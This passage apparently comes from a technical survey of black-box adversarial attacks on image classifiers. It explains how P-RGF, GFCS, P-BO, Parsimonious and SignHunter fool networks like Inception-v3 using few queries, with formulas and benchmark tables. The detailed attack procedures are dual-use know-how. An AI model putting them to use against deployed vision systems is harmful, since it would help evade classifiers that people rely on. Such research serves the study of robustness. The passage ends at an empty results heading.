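One finite-difference query along *v* gives the numerator. If the result is negative, the attacker replaces *v* with −*v*, so even a surrogate gradient that points the wrong way can be useful.

For the denominator, the attacker measures the slopes along *S* random unit vectors *w*ₛ. Each squared slope averages ‖∇*L*‖²/*d*, so

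$$\|\nabla L\|_2\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(w_s\cdot\nabla L)^2}.$$

Cheng and colleagues set *S* = 10 and repeat this measurement only every ten steps, because the length of the gradient changes slowly. With ten random slopes, the standard formula for a sum of squared normal variables gives a typical error of about 22%, which is small enough to tell a cosine of 0.1 from one of 0.001.

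Estimating α therefore requires about two queries per step on average. When λ\* = 1, a whole step takes around three queries, including the one at the current image, instead of more than 50.

### Adding the data prior

P-RGF can also use tiles, as Bandits does. The attacker draws each random vector on a 50 × 50 × 3 grid and enlarges it to full size, then removes its component along *v*, rescales it and mixes it with *v* as before. Only the random part is tiled, so *v* can still vary between pixels in the same tile.

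The thresholds now depend on *A*, the cosine between the true gradient and its tiled version, which the attacker estimates with a further batch of tiled probes. With *m* = 7,500 grid values, λ\* is 0 when α² is at most *A*²/(*m* + 2*k* − 2) and 1 when α² is at least *A*²(2*k* − 1)/*m*. If *A* were 0.5, the thresholds on α would be about 0.006 and 0.057. Random probing is now more accurate, so α must be about three times as large as before for the surrogate to replace it entirely.

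### Results on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image and a ResNet-152 network as the surrogate. They set the perturbation limit ε to 0.05 under ℓ∞ and √(0.001·*d*) under ℓ2. For Inception-v3, the ℓ2 limit is 16.4, more than three times the 5 used in the Bandits paper, so the ℓ2 query counts from the two papers aren't comparable. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

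| Norm | Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | NES | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 98.4%, 969 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, both priors | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
| ℓ2 | RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| ℓ2 | P-RGF | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| ℓ2 | RGF with tiles | 99.1%, 910 | 100%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| ℓ2 | P-RGF with tiles | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |
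| ℓ∞ | NES | 87.5%, 1,850 | 95.6%, 1,477 | 94.5%, 1,405 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, both priors | 94.7%, 1,099 | 95.1%, 288 | 96.5%, 651 |
| ℓ∞ | RGF | 94.4%, 1,565 | 98.8%, 1,064 | 99.4%, 990 |
| ℓ∞ | P-RGF | 93.8%, 979 | 98.5%, 635 | 99.0%, 507 |
| ℓ∞ | RGF with tiles | 97.2%, 1,034 | 100%, 502 | 99.7%, 595 |
| ℓ∞ | P-RGF with tiles | 97.3%, 812 | 99.7%, 370 | 99.6%, 388 |

Without tiles, using the surrogate reduced the mean number of queries under ℓ2 by a factor of 1.8 on Inception-v3 and 2.5 on ResNet-50, the target most similar to the surrogate. With tiles, the factors were only 1.4 and 1.8 under ℓ2, and 1.3 and 1.5 under ℓ∞. The benefits of the two priors therefore overlap, and tiles can be used without a surrogate.

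Choosing λ at each step substantially reduced the number of queries. On Inception-v3 under ℓ2, P-RGF needed 745 queries with λ\*, compared with 1,119 with λ fixed at 0.5 and 1,021 with λ fixed at 0.05. With a fixed λ below 1, the attack sends 50 probes at every step. With λ\*, it skips the probes whenever λ\* = 1, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

Mixing *v* into the probes is not essential. In the paper's appendix, Cheng and colleagues instead compute a plain RGF estimate and then average it with *v*, again skipping the probes when the surrogate is good enough. Under ℓ2, without tiles, this method took 735, 320 and 250 queries on the three targets, slightly fewer than P-RGF.

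In the attacks on Inception-v3, the surrogate's gradient agreed best with the target's at the beginning. It became less useful as the attack changed the image, so λ\* fell.

### The failure on MNIST

P-RGF did badly on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, in *Black-box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019). Huang and Zhang ran untargeted attacks on three networks with ε = 0.2 under ℓ∞ and a budget of 50,000 queries. The surrogate had the same architecture as one of the targets, ConvNet1, but different weights. They also tested NES and P-RGF starting from an adversarial image made on the surrogate with PGD.

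| Attack | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97.88%, 4,380 | 90.32%, 5,428 | 99.98%, 1,183 |
| NES from surrogate's image | 98.65%, 2,113 | 90.22%, 4,691 | 99.99%, 818 |
| P-RGF | 68.53%, 16,135 | 39.85%, 29,692 | 90.42%, 8,289 |
| P-RGF from surrogate's image | 66.34%, 16,428 | 27.57%, 35,576 | 68.39%, 18,818 |

These query averages include a penalty for failure. Huang and Zhang raise every attack to the success rate of the best one by counting each missing success as 50,000 queries. Without the penalty, P-RGF's successful attacks on ConvNet1 averaged about 1,250 queries, against about 4,020 for NES. But P-RGF failed on nearly a third of the images, and those it succeeded on may have been the easier ones. On FCNet, it needed more queries than NES even when it succeeded, roughly 3,870 against 1,180.

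Huang and Zhang's explanation is that gradient information is local and can be misleading. A gradient describes the surrogate's loss only very close to the current image. After a few steps, the attack may have fooled the surrogate but not the target, and the surrogate's gradient is then little help in fooling the target.

The runs that began from the surrogate's adversarial image support this. Starting there halved the queries NES needed on ConvNet1 but lowered P-RGF's success rate on all three networks, so the surrogate's gradient was not a useful guide from that point on.

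Still, a misleading gradient can't be the whole explanation. P-RGF measures α so that it can ignore a bad surrogate, and it should then do about as well as plain RGF. One possible cause is the tiles, since Huang and Zhang tested the version with the data prior. On a 28 × 28 image, tiles may blur the details that matter, which would leave the attack with poor probes when it ignores the surrogate. Another possible cause is that λ\* is optimal only for a single step. The surrogate's gradient can pass the test many times in a row and still lead to a point where the target's loss stops rising. Runs of plain RGF and of P-RGF without tiles would help separate these causes, but the MNIST comparison includes neither.

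The failure did not recur in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. With four networks as surrogates and ε = 0.03125, P-RGF needed 277 queries on VGG19 and 635 on ResNet-34, while NES needed 924 and 1,255. The targeted results were mixed. With the target label "tench", P-RGF beat NES on VGG19, which is closely related to VGG16, one of the surrogates. On MobileNetV2, which was not closely related to any surrogate, P-RGF succeeded less often than NES (88.9% against 97.8%) and used more queries.

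### When a prior provably does no harm

In their 2021 convergence analysis, Cheng, Wu and Zhu asked whether a bad prior can slow an attack down. They analysed a slightly different estimator, which measures the slope along *v* once and the slopes along *k* random directions at right angles to it. It then projects the gradient onto the space that all of these span. The expected squared cosine is

$$\alpha^2+\frac{k}{d-1}\,(1-\alpha^2),$$

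which is never less than *k*/*d*, the value for plain RGF. Their bound on the remaining error after *T* steps shrinks as this squared cosine grows. Whatever the prior, the guaranteed rate per step is therefore at least as good as RGF's, at the price of one extra query per step. The same argument applies if *v* is the previous gradient estimate instead of a surrogate's gradient.

The proof requires a smooth convex function, and a classifier's loss isn't one, so the proof doesn't contradict the MNIST results. It also doesn't cover the 2019 estimator, which wastes information by measuring the slope along *v* again in every mixed probe. In the earlier example with α = 0.015, projection would give a cosine of 0.0203 instead of 0.0163. But with a good surrogate, skipping the probes is still better, because at α = 0.1 the 50 random directions would raise the cosine only from 0.100 to 0.101.

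### Trying the surrogate's gradient first

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, dropped gradient estimation altogether. Their attack, GFCS, goes like this:

1. Compute the surrogate's loss gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1.
2. Take a fixed-length step along it and query the target. Keep the step if the target's loss has risen; otherwise try the opposite step.
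3. If both fail, try the next surrogate, if there is one.
4. If every surrogate fails, give each class score a random weight between −1 and 1, and use the gradient of the weighted sum as the next direction. Repeat with new weights until a step raises the target's loss, then return to the loss gradient.

The fallback directions all lie in the space spanned by the gradients of the surrogate's class scores. This space has at most 1,000 dimensions for an ImageNet network, so the fallback also searches far fewer directions than random probing.

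Lord and colleagues compared the attacks on 2,000 images per target, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the same ℓ2 and query limits as in the P-RGF paper. They report median queries because a few very hard images can dominate the mean.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, retuned | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
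| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

Retuning alone cut the number of queries P-RGF needed by a factor of about three to four, so some of its original queries were due to cautious settings. GFCS used four to eight times fewer queries than the retuned P-RGF, with almost the same success rate.

Lord and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated how often surrogate gradients fail to transfer, but their ablation shows why the fallback is necessary. Using only the loss gradient of the single surrogate, the attack succeeded on 58.6% of images for VGG-16, 75.9% for ResNet-50 and 38.3% for Inception-v3. With four surrogates, the Inception-v3 figure rose to 80.2%. Huang and Zhang's warning about misleading gradients therefore holds for many images, but the attack succeeds on most of them when it can also try other, easily computed directions.

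A better transfer direction can also help. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) describes targeted attacks that run for 15 steps and use P-RGF for the last five. In these attacks, directions based on the surrogate's internal features gave a higher success rate than directions from a standard transfer attack for every pair of networks tested.

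The very low query counts for GFCS depend on a favourable set-up, in which the surrogates and targets had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same collection of photographs. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that knowing the target's training data and number of classes violates the black-box assumption, and find that it inflates measured transfer rates. An attacker facing a private model with unfamiliar classes should expect a lower α and to need more queries.

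### Using the surrogate's whole loss function

A surrogate can also predict the loss at distant points, which a single gradient can't do. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao et al., 2024) uses these predictions in an attack called P-BO. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to all the losses measured so far and uses it to choose the next query. The model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty for every image in the ε-ball, and the attack queries the image where predicted loss plus weighted uncertainty is highest.

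An ordinary Gaussian process starts by predicting zero everywhere. P-BO starts from the surrogate's loss *f*′ instead, so the queries only have to reveal how the target's loss *f* differs from it. After *T* queries at *x*₁, …, *x*_T, the predicted loss is

$$\mu_T(x)=f'(x)+\mathbf{k}_T(x)^{\top}\mathbf{K}_T^{-1}\,(\mathbf{y}_T-\mathbf{y}'_T),$$

where **y**_T and **y**′_T list the target's and the surrogate's losses at the queried images. The vector **k**_T(*x*) and the matrix **K**_T measure how close the images are to one another, so a correction found at one image carries over to its neighbours.

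Cheng, Miao and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is the total shortfall from the highest loss in the ε-ball. The bound is proportional to ‖*f* − *f*′‖, the distance between the two loss functions. If the functions are unrelated, this distance can exceed ‖*f*‖, and the bound is then worse than with no prior at all. P-BO therefore uses λ*f*′ in place of *f*′, and the weight that minimizes the distance is

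$$\lambda^*=\frac{\langle f,f'\rangle}{\|f'\|^2}.$$

Like the λ of P-RGF, this weight falls to zero when the surrogate has nothing in common with the target. With the exact λ\*, the bound can't be worse than it is without a prior, but an attacker has to estimate λ\* from queries. Cheng, Miao and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, with fewer than 20 queries on average.

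### Correcting the surrogate during the attack

All of these attacks keep the surrogate's weights fixed. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a surrogate on the target's outputs and retrain it after each failed attack. For each image under attack, they draw 10,000 other images at random, keep the 299 closest to it and query the target on all 300. They train a small network on the outputs and run a white-box attack on it. The attack ends if the resulting image fools the target. Otherwise, they add the image and the target's output to the training set, shrink the search region around the failed attempt, then retrain the network and attack it again.

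This addresses Huang and Zhang's objection, because every misleading result becomes training data near the place where the surrogate was wrong. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that, under assumptions about the surrogate, the method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. Those assumptions must fail for any image that has no adversarial example within the perturbation limit. Chistyakova and Pautov also report better results than earlier black-box attacks on ImageNet, including against vision transformers.

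The method doesn't need a ready-made network that resembles the target, and it works with labels alone as well as with scores. But it uses 300 queries before its first attempt on an image, whereas GFCS with a well-matched surrogate usually finished within 20.

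## The Parsimonious attack: choosing +ε or −ε for each block of pixels

Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can also fool a classifier without estimating its gradient. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) allowed only the largest permitted changes, +ε or −ε for every pixel value, and searched directly for a combination that fools the target. Their attack, which later papers call Parsimonious, has no step size to tune and needs no surrogate model. On Inception-v3, its successful attacks took about 30% fewer queries than those of Bandits, and it failed on fewer images.

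### Why the search looks only at vertices

Write δ for the perturbation and *g* for the gradient of the loss at the original image. To first order,

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;L(x,y)+\sum_i \delta_i\,g_i,\qquad -\epsilon\le\delta_i\le\epsilon .$$

Each δ*ᵢ* appears in only one term of the sum, so the attacker can choose each one separately. The best choice is +ε if *gᵢ* is positive and −ε if it is negative. If *gᵢ* is zero, the choice makes no difference. The linear approximation therefore always reaches its maximum at a perturbation whose entries are all +ε or −ε. These perturbations are the vertices of the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube in *d* dimensions.

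This doesn't prove that a nonlinear loss is highest at a vertex. If the loss peaks when one pixel value changes by ε/2, for example, neither +ε nor −ε reaches the peak. A convex loss would still have its maximum at a vertex, but a deep network's loss isn't convex. Some images may have adversarial examples inside the ball but none at its vertices.

Moon and colleagues therefore examined the perturbations that white-box attacks produce. They ran PGD until it converged on CIFAR-10 images, with ε set to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and found that most of the changes were exactly +8 or −8. Results on ImageNet were similar. This is partly because each ℓ∞ PGD step moves every pixel value by the full step size, so a value whose gradient entry keeps the same sign soon reaches the limit. The finding suggests that most gradient signs stay the same during an attack, but a better perturbation could still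 exist away from the vertices.

In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) later found a lower figure, with 70.43% of the perturbation values at ±ε across 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They use this to justify searching only the extremes, although nearly 30% of the values lie elsewhere. Some of those values may belong to pixels too dark or too bright to change by the full ε.

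*An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared five targeted attacks directly on ResNet-50 networks, with limits of 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. The two that search only vertices, Parsimonious and Square Attack, generally succeeded more often than a gradient-estimating attack and a genetic algorithm.

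The exception was at very small ε on ImageNet, where an attack by Ughi and colleagues matched or beat Parsimonious. Their attack fits a simple model to the measured losses and moves to the model's best point. In general, that point need not be a vertex of the ball, but they used a linear model, whose best point within a box is a vertex. The advantage may therefore come from combining several measurements before each move rather than from leaving the vertices.

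### Turning the attack into a choice of pixels

With only two options per pixel value, the attacker just has to decide which values go up. Let *V* be the set of all pixel values in the image, counting the three colours separately, and let *S* be the ones that get +ε. All the others get −ε. The attacker then looks for the set *S* that maximizes

$$F(S)=f\Big(x+\epsilon\sum_{i\in S}e_i-\epsilon\sum_{i\notin S}e_i\Big),$$

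where *eᵢ* is a vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. In an untargeted attack, *f* is the loss for the correct label. In a targeted attack, it is minus the loss for the chosen label. Evaluating *F* for one set takes one query. (Moon and colleagues call this discrete problem a "discrete surrogate", but it has nothing to do with surrogate models.)

The search starts with *S* empty, which darkens the whole image by ε. The marginal gain of an element *e* is the amount by which adding it to *S* raises *F*:

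$$\Delta(e\mid S)=F(S\cup\{e\})-F(S).$$

Adding *e* to *S* changes the perturbation of one pixel value from −ε to +ε. If the loss were exactly linear, the marginal gain would be 2ε*gₑ* regardless of what else was in *S*. Finding the best set would then take one query for each pixel value plus one for the starting image. For Inception-v3 that is 268,204 queries, the same number needed to compute one exact gradient.

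The attack saves queries mainly by changing large blocks of pixels together. Restricting the search to vertices doesn't save queries on its own. It also helps to keep a useful change as soon as the attack finds one. NES and Bandits query images with tiny perturbations to choose a step, whereas this attack tests a change by querying the image that keeping it would produce.

### Diminishing returns, and a two-pixel exception

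If the loss isn't linear, the gain from changing one pixel depends on the others. Trying every combination would take 2^|*V*| queries, so Moon and colleagues turned to a property that makes this kind of problem easier. A set function is submodular if an element never gains more from being added later:

$$\Delta(e\mid A)\ge\Delta(e\mid B)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B \text{ and } e\notin B .$$

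Submodular functions have diminishing returns. To maximize such a function *F*, local search adds elements to a set as long as this raises *F*, then removes elements as long as that raises *F*, and repeats until neither helps. If *F* is never negative, either the final set or its complement is guaranteed to have at least a third of the highest possible value.

Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that *F* need not be submodular. Take an image with pixel values (0, 0), set ε = 1, and let the loss be

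$$f(x)=\log\big(1+e^{\,x_1+x_2}\big).$$

This is the loss of a simple two-class classifier that becomes less sure of the correct label as *x*₁ + *x*₂ grows. There are four possible sets:

| Set *S* | Perturbed image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (−1, −1) | 0.13 |
| {1} | (1, −1) | 0.69 |
| {2} | (−1, 1) | 0.69 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1) | 2.13 |

Adding pixel 2 to the empty set raises the loss by 0.57, but adding it after pixel 1 raises the loss by 1.43. The returns increase because the loss is nearly flat while the classifier is confident and gets steeper as confidence falls. Returns also increase in any two-class classifier with a linear score, whenever two changes each raise the loss. In a targeted attack on such a classifier, returns diminish because the log-probability of the chosen label levels off as it approaches its maximum. A deep network can show both increasing and diminishing returns.

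The one-third guarantee weakens when *F* is not submodular. To measure by how much, Moon and colleagues use a submodularity index λ. For two elements, it compares the sum of their separate gains with their joint gain, and λ is the lowest value of this difference over all pairs and starting sets. In the example, the separate gains are 0.57 each and the joint gain is 2.00, so λ is about −0.87. If *C* is the best possible set and *S* is where local search ends, then either *S* or its complement has a value of at least

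$$\tfrac13\big(F(C)+\xi\lambda\big),$$

provided the expression in brackets is not negative. For a submodular function the correction disappears. Otherwise ξ, which depends on the sizes and overlap of *S* and *C*, determines how much the guarantee loses.

In practice, ξ is so large that the guarantee is probably worthless. Suppose there are 192 elements, *S* and *C* each contain 96, and the two sets share 48. Then ξ is 9,168, and even a λ of −0.001 subtracts about 9.2 from *F*(*C*). A loss of 9.2 already means the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.0001. The theorem also assumes that local search runs until no single change helps, but the attack stops well before that to save queries. In a targeted attack, *F* is negative, so the attacker has to add a constant to make the theorem apply, and the guarantee is then a third of the shifted value.

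The experimental support is stronger. Moon and colleagues compared the final losses from greedy addition and local search with those from white-box PGD on 100 random CIFAR-10 images. Greedy addition gave losses comparable to PGD's, and local search gave slightly higher losses. So a simple search over vertices can find perturbations about as damaging as those found with the true gradient, at least when the number of queries isn't limited.

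### Avoiding repeated measurements

The obvious greedy method measures the gain of every remaining element, adds the best one and then measures all the others again. With 192 elements, choosing 96 of them this way would take 13,872 queries, which is already over the usual budget. Moon and colleagues used a faster version from the 1970s, known as lazy greedy. It keeps old measurements in a heap, a data structure that always has the largest stored value at the top:

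1. Measure the gain of every element outside *S*, with one query each, and store the gains in the heap.
2. Take the top element off the heap and measure its gain again, given the current *S*.
3. If the new gain is positive and still higher than the next stored value, add the element to *S*. If it is higher but not positive, stop.
4. Otherwise put the element back with its new gain, and return to step 2.

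Suppose the three highest stored gains are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The attacker remeasures the gain of the top element. If it is now 0.7, it still exceeds 0.5, so the attacker can add the element after a single query. If it is 0.45, the attacker puts the element back in the heap and next measures the one stored at 0.5.

This shortcut relies on submodularity, which means that gains can only shrink as elements are added. An old measurement is then an upper bound on the present gain, so an element whose newly measured gain exceeds every other stored value must be the best. When gains can grow, as in the two-pixel example, the stored values may be too low. Choosing a slightly worse element first does little harm, because the better one will usually be added later. A more serious error is leaving out an element whose gain has changed from negative to positive, which can happen if the search stops before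 measuring it again.

After the additions, the algorithm runs a deletion pass, which works the same way but measures how much *F* rises when an element leaves *S* and its pixel value returns to −ε. This pass can undo early choices that later ones have made harmful. The algorithm then compares *S* with its complement and keeps whichever has the higher *F*, since the theorem guarantees only that one of the two is good.

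### Starting with 192 blocks

Even the lazy method has to measure every element at least once, which is too expensive for single pixels. Moon and colleagues therefore begin with large square blocks and give all the pixel values in a block the same sign. For ImageNet, they build the perturbation on a 256 × 256 grid and enlarge it to the 299 × 299 pixels of an Inception-v3 image by copying the nearest value. With blocks 32 pixels wide, this gives

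$$\frac{256}{32}\times\frac{256}{32}\times 3 \;=\; 8\times 8\times 3 \;=\; 192$$

choices, each a block in one colour.

Measuring all 192 gains before changing any block would still waste queries, since half of the successful untargeted attacks in the main test needed no more than 237 queries in total. The attacker therefore splits the blocks into three batches of 64 and finishes the additions and deletions in one batch before starting the next. This lets the first block change after about 65 queries, but the attacker picks the best block only within a batch.

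When a pass over all the blocks ends, each block splits into four smaller ones that inherit its sign. The image stays the same at that moment, so the split itself takes no queries, and the search continues with more freedom. The number of choices grows quickly:

| Block width on the 256 × 256 grid | Choices |
|---|---|
| 32 | 192 |
| 16 | 768 |
| 8 | 3,072 |
| 4 | 12,288 |
| 2 | 49,152 |
| 1 | 196,608 |

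With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack can't measure all the 4-pixel blocks once, but most successful attacks end much sooner. If half of the 192 starting blocks end up at +ε, the first pass takes at least 384 queries: 192 to measure the initial gains, 96 to check the added blocks again and 96 to consider deleting them. The median is 237 queries, so the typical successful attack probably never splits a block.

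Like the tiles in Bandits, these blocks rely on the data prior that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. To first order, moving a block from −ε to +ε changes the loss by 2ε times the sum of its gradient entries. If the entries had random signs, they would mostly cancel. A block covers about 37 × 37 pixels of the enlarged image, so in that case the best choice of block signs would achieve only about 1/37 of the rise in loss available from choosing each pixel's sign separately. Since such large blocks succeed, the gradient entries must often be biased towards one sign over wide areas.

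Parsimonious can eventually represent differences between single pixels, unlike Bandits, which keeps its tiles at one size. Wang and colleagues object that coarse searches cover only some of the possible perturbations, so even unlimited queries can't guarantee finding the best one. For Parsimonious, this limitation depends mainly on how many queries are allowed, because its blocks keep shrinking.

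GreedyPixel works on single pixels from the start. It uses a surrogate model's gradient to decide which pixels to try first, then tests all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for a pixel's three colours. One pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and would take 715,208 on a 299 × 299 image, so an attacker with a normal query budget would have to rely on the surrogate to put the right pixels first.

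### Results on Inception-v3

Moon and colleagues compared their attack with NES and Bandits on 10,000 ImageNet images for the main untargeted test and 1,000 for the targeted test. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. They reran Bandits with up-to-date settings from its developers, and its untargeted success rate was 94.9%, close to the published 95.4%. The mean and median query counts cover only successful attacks.

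| Attack type and ε | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 0.05 | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 |
| Untargeted, 0.05 | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
| Untargeted, 0.05 | Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |
| Untargeted, 0.03 | NES | 74.8% | 2,049 | 1,200 | 2,049 |
| Untargeted, 0.03 | Bandits | 91.3% | 1,382 | 520 | 774 |
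| Untargeted, 0.03 | Parsimonious | 95.9% | 1,129 | 420 | 537 |
| Untargeted, 0.01 | NES | 48.2% | 3,598 | 3,000 | 3,598 |
| Untargeted, 0.01 | Bandits | 72.4% | 2,318 | 1,374 | 1,052 |
| Untargeted, 0.01 | Parsimonious | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 | 852 |
| Targeted, 0.05 | NES | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 | 16,284 |
| Targeted, 0.05 | Bandits | 92.3% | 26,421 | 18,642 | 26,421 |
| Targeted, 0.05 | Parsimonious | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 | 7,371 |

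At ε = 0.05, the median query counts for untargeted attacks are fairly close, at 237 for Parsimonious and 286 for Bandits. The difference is larger on the harder images, and Parsimonious has a failure rate of 1.5%, compared with 5.1% for Bandits. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, Parsimonious averages about 860 queries and Bandits 1,490, a factor of 1.7.

This factor falls as ε gets smaller, to about 1.4 at 0.03 and 1.2 at 0.01, although the gap in success rates widens from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points. With a smaller ε, each change has less effect on the classifier's output, so the attacker has to get more of the signs right, which takes smaller blocks and more queries. White-box PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of images at ε = 0.01, so adversarial examples existed for nearly all of the images on which Parsimonious failed to find one within the query budget.

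In targeted attacks, Parsimonious used less than half as many queries as NES, while Bandits used 1.6 times as many as NES and succeeded less often. Moon and colleagues had no earlier targeted results for Bandits to copy settings from, so they tried 20 combinations of its two learning rates. They kept the probe and tile sizes at the values used for untargeted attacks, so a wider search might have helped Bandits somewhat.

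Their NES also had an advantage over the one in the Bandits paper because it used momentum, which gives NES a time prior of its own. But changing the momentum setting made little difference. NES averaged between 16,284 and 16,977 queries at all three values they tried, so momentum alone is unlikely to explain why Bandits fell behind.

CIFAR-10 gave the same ranking in an untargeted test on a network trained to resist attacks.

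### How much tuning the attack needs

Moon and colleagues retuned NES and Bandits for the smaller values of ε but kept the same starting block size for Parsimonious. In the untargeted ImageNet test, they also tried Parsimonious with starting blocks of 32, 64 and 128 pixels, which give 192, 48 and 12 choices of +ε or −ε. For Bandits, they tried three values each for the two probe sizes and the tile grid. The success rate of Parsimonious stayed high throughout, while Bandits varied more in both success rate and query count.

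This comparison slightly favours Parsimonious, because its one setting varied by a factor of four, whereas each of the Bandits probe sizes varied by a factor of 100. Moon and colleagues call the starting block size their only hyperparameter, but they also had to choose a batch size and the number of passes at each block size. Still, Parsimonious has no learning rates or probe sizes to set.

In later tests on undefended networks, Parsimonious was competitive but usually did worse than Square Attack. When Ughi and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.05, Parsimonious had succeeded on 94% of attempts after 1,000 queries and Square Attack on 97%. On their undefended ImageNet network, Parsimonious's success rate averaged 4.5 percentage points lower than Square Attack's. On networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, however, they found Parsimonious generally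 the strongest of the five attacks they tested. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, also ranks Square Attack first among score-based attacks that rely on random search. The attacks it ranks highest overall, including P-RGF, combine queries with a surrogate model.

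## SignHunter and Square Attack: simpler searches over extreme perturbations

Parsimonious measures the gains of a batch of blocks before it changes any of them. SignHunter and Square Attack, two other attacks from 2019, instead change a block, query the target model once and keep the change if the loss has gone up. SignHunter works through the blocks in a fixed order, while Square Attack picks them at random. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, both needed fewer queries than Bandits and Parsimonious.

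### Searching for signs alone

An ℓ∞ step uses only the signs of the gradient entries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, therefore search only for signs. Let *q* be a list of *d* signs, each +1 or −1, and *g* the gradient. To first order, moving from *x* to *x* + ε*q* raises the loss by

$$\epsilon\, q\cdot g \;=\; \epsilon\Big(\sum_{q_i\ \text{right}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{q_i\ \text{wrong}} |g_i|\Big).$$

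A wrong sign weakens the attack only slightly where the gradient is small. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the coin-flip experiment from *Prior Convictions*, but kept the correct signs for the largest gradient entries instead of for a random selection. With the top 30% correct and the rest random, a single step fooled networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet about 70% of the time.

Finding every sign would take too many queries anyway. Even if each query revealed exactly how many signs were wrong, the attacker would need at least *d*/log₂(*d* + 1) queries to identify them all, which is about 14,900 for Inception-v3. The loss doesn't reveal this number directly, because large gradient entries count for more than small ones. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried estimating it from the loss, but the known search methods broke down when the estimates were off. SignHunter works with the loss itself and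 tries to get the most useful signs early:

1. Choose any list of signs *s*, such as all +1, and query the target model at *x* + ε*s*.
2. Flip every sign and query again. Keep the flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far, and undo it otherwise.
3. Do the same with the first half of the signs, then with the second half.
4. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single pixel values.
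5. Stop as soon as the label changes. If the pass ends first, start a new one from the perturbed image.

On the first pass, every query uses a perturbation of full size, so it is also an attempt to fool the classifier.

### A pass over eight pixel values

Suppose the loss is linear and the gradient entries are 3, 2, 4, −1, −2, −3, 1 and −2. The score *q* · *g* is then at most 18, the sum of the entries' absolute values.

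| Query | Signs flipped | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (all +1) | 2 | start |
| 2 | 1–8 | −2 | undone |
| 3 | 1–4 | −14 | undone |
| 4 | 5–8 | 14 | kept |
| 5–8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 in turn | 4, 8, 4, 12 | all undone |
| 9–11 | 1, 2, 3 in turn | 8, 10, 6 | all undone |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | kept |
| 13–14 | 5, 6 in turn | 12, 10 | both undone |
| 15 | 7 | 18 | kept |
| 16 | 8 | 14 | undone |

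The pass takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 queries. Flipping the eight signs one at a time would give the same answer in only nine. But after four queries, SignHunter reaches a score of 14, with six of the eight signs correct, while the one-at-a-time method would still have a score of 2.

For an image, only the early part of the pass matters, because a full pass takes too many queries. On Inception-v3 it takes more than half a million, and a budget of 10,000 runs out while each block still contains 33 numbers.

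### When the search is exact

A full pass finds every sign correctly if the loss is separable, meaning that each sign contributes its own term to the total regardless of the others, as in a linear loss. The last round flips each sign individually, and with a separable loss, a flip raises the loss exactly when that sign was wrong.

The result is the perturbation made by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that takes one step of size ε along the gradient's signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter does at least as well as FGSM after a full pass, provided that finite differences approximate the slopes well. This condition is strong because SignHunter measures the loss a full ε away from the image, where a linear approximation is less reliable than it is near the image. But they point out that it is enough for the measurements to rank the sign lists in the right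 order. In the two-pixel example from the Parsimonious paper, the gain from one pixel depends on the other but is always positive, so SignHunter would still find the best signs.

The theorem no longer applies in a deep network, where changing one block can make an earlier choice harmful. SignHunter can undo some of these mistakes because it tests each pixel value again at every block size.

### SignHunter's results

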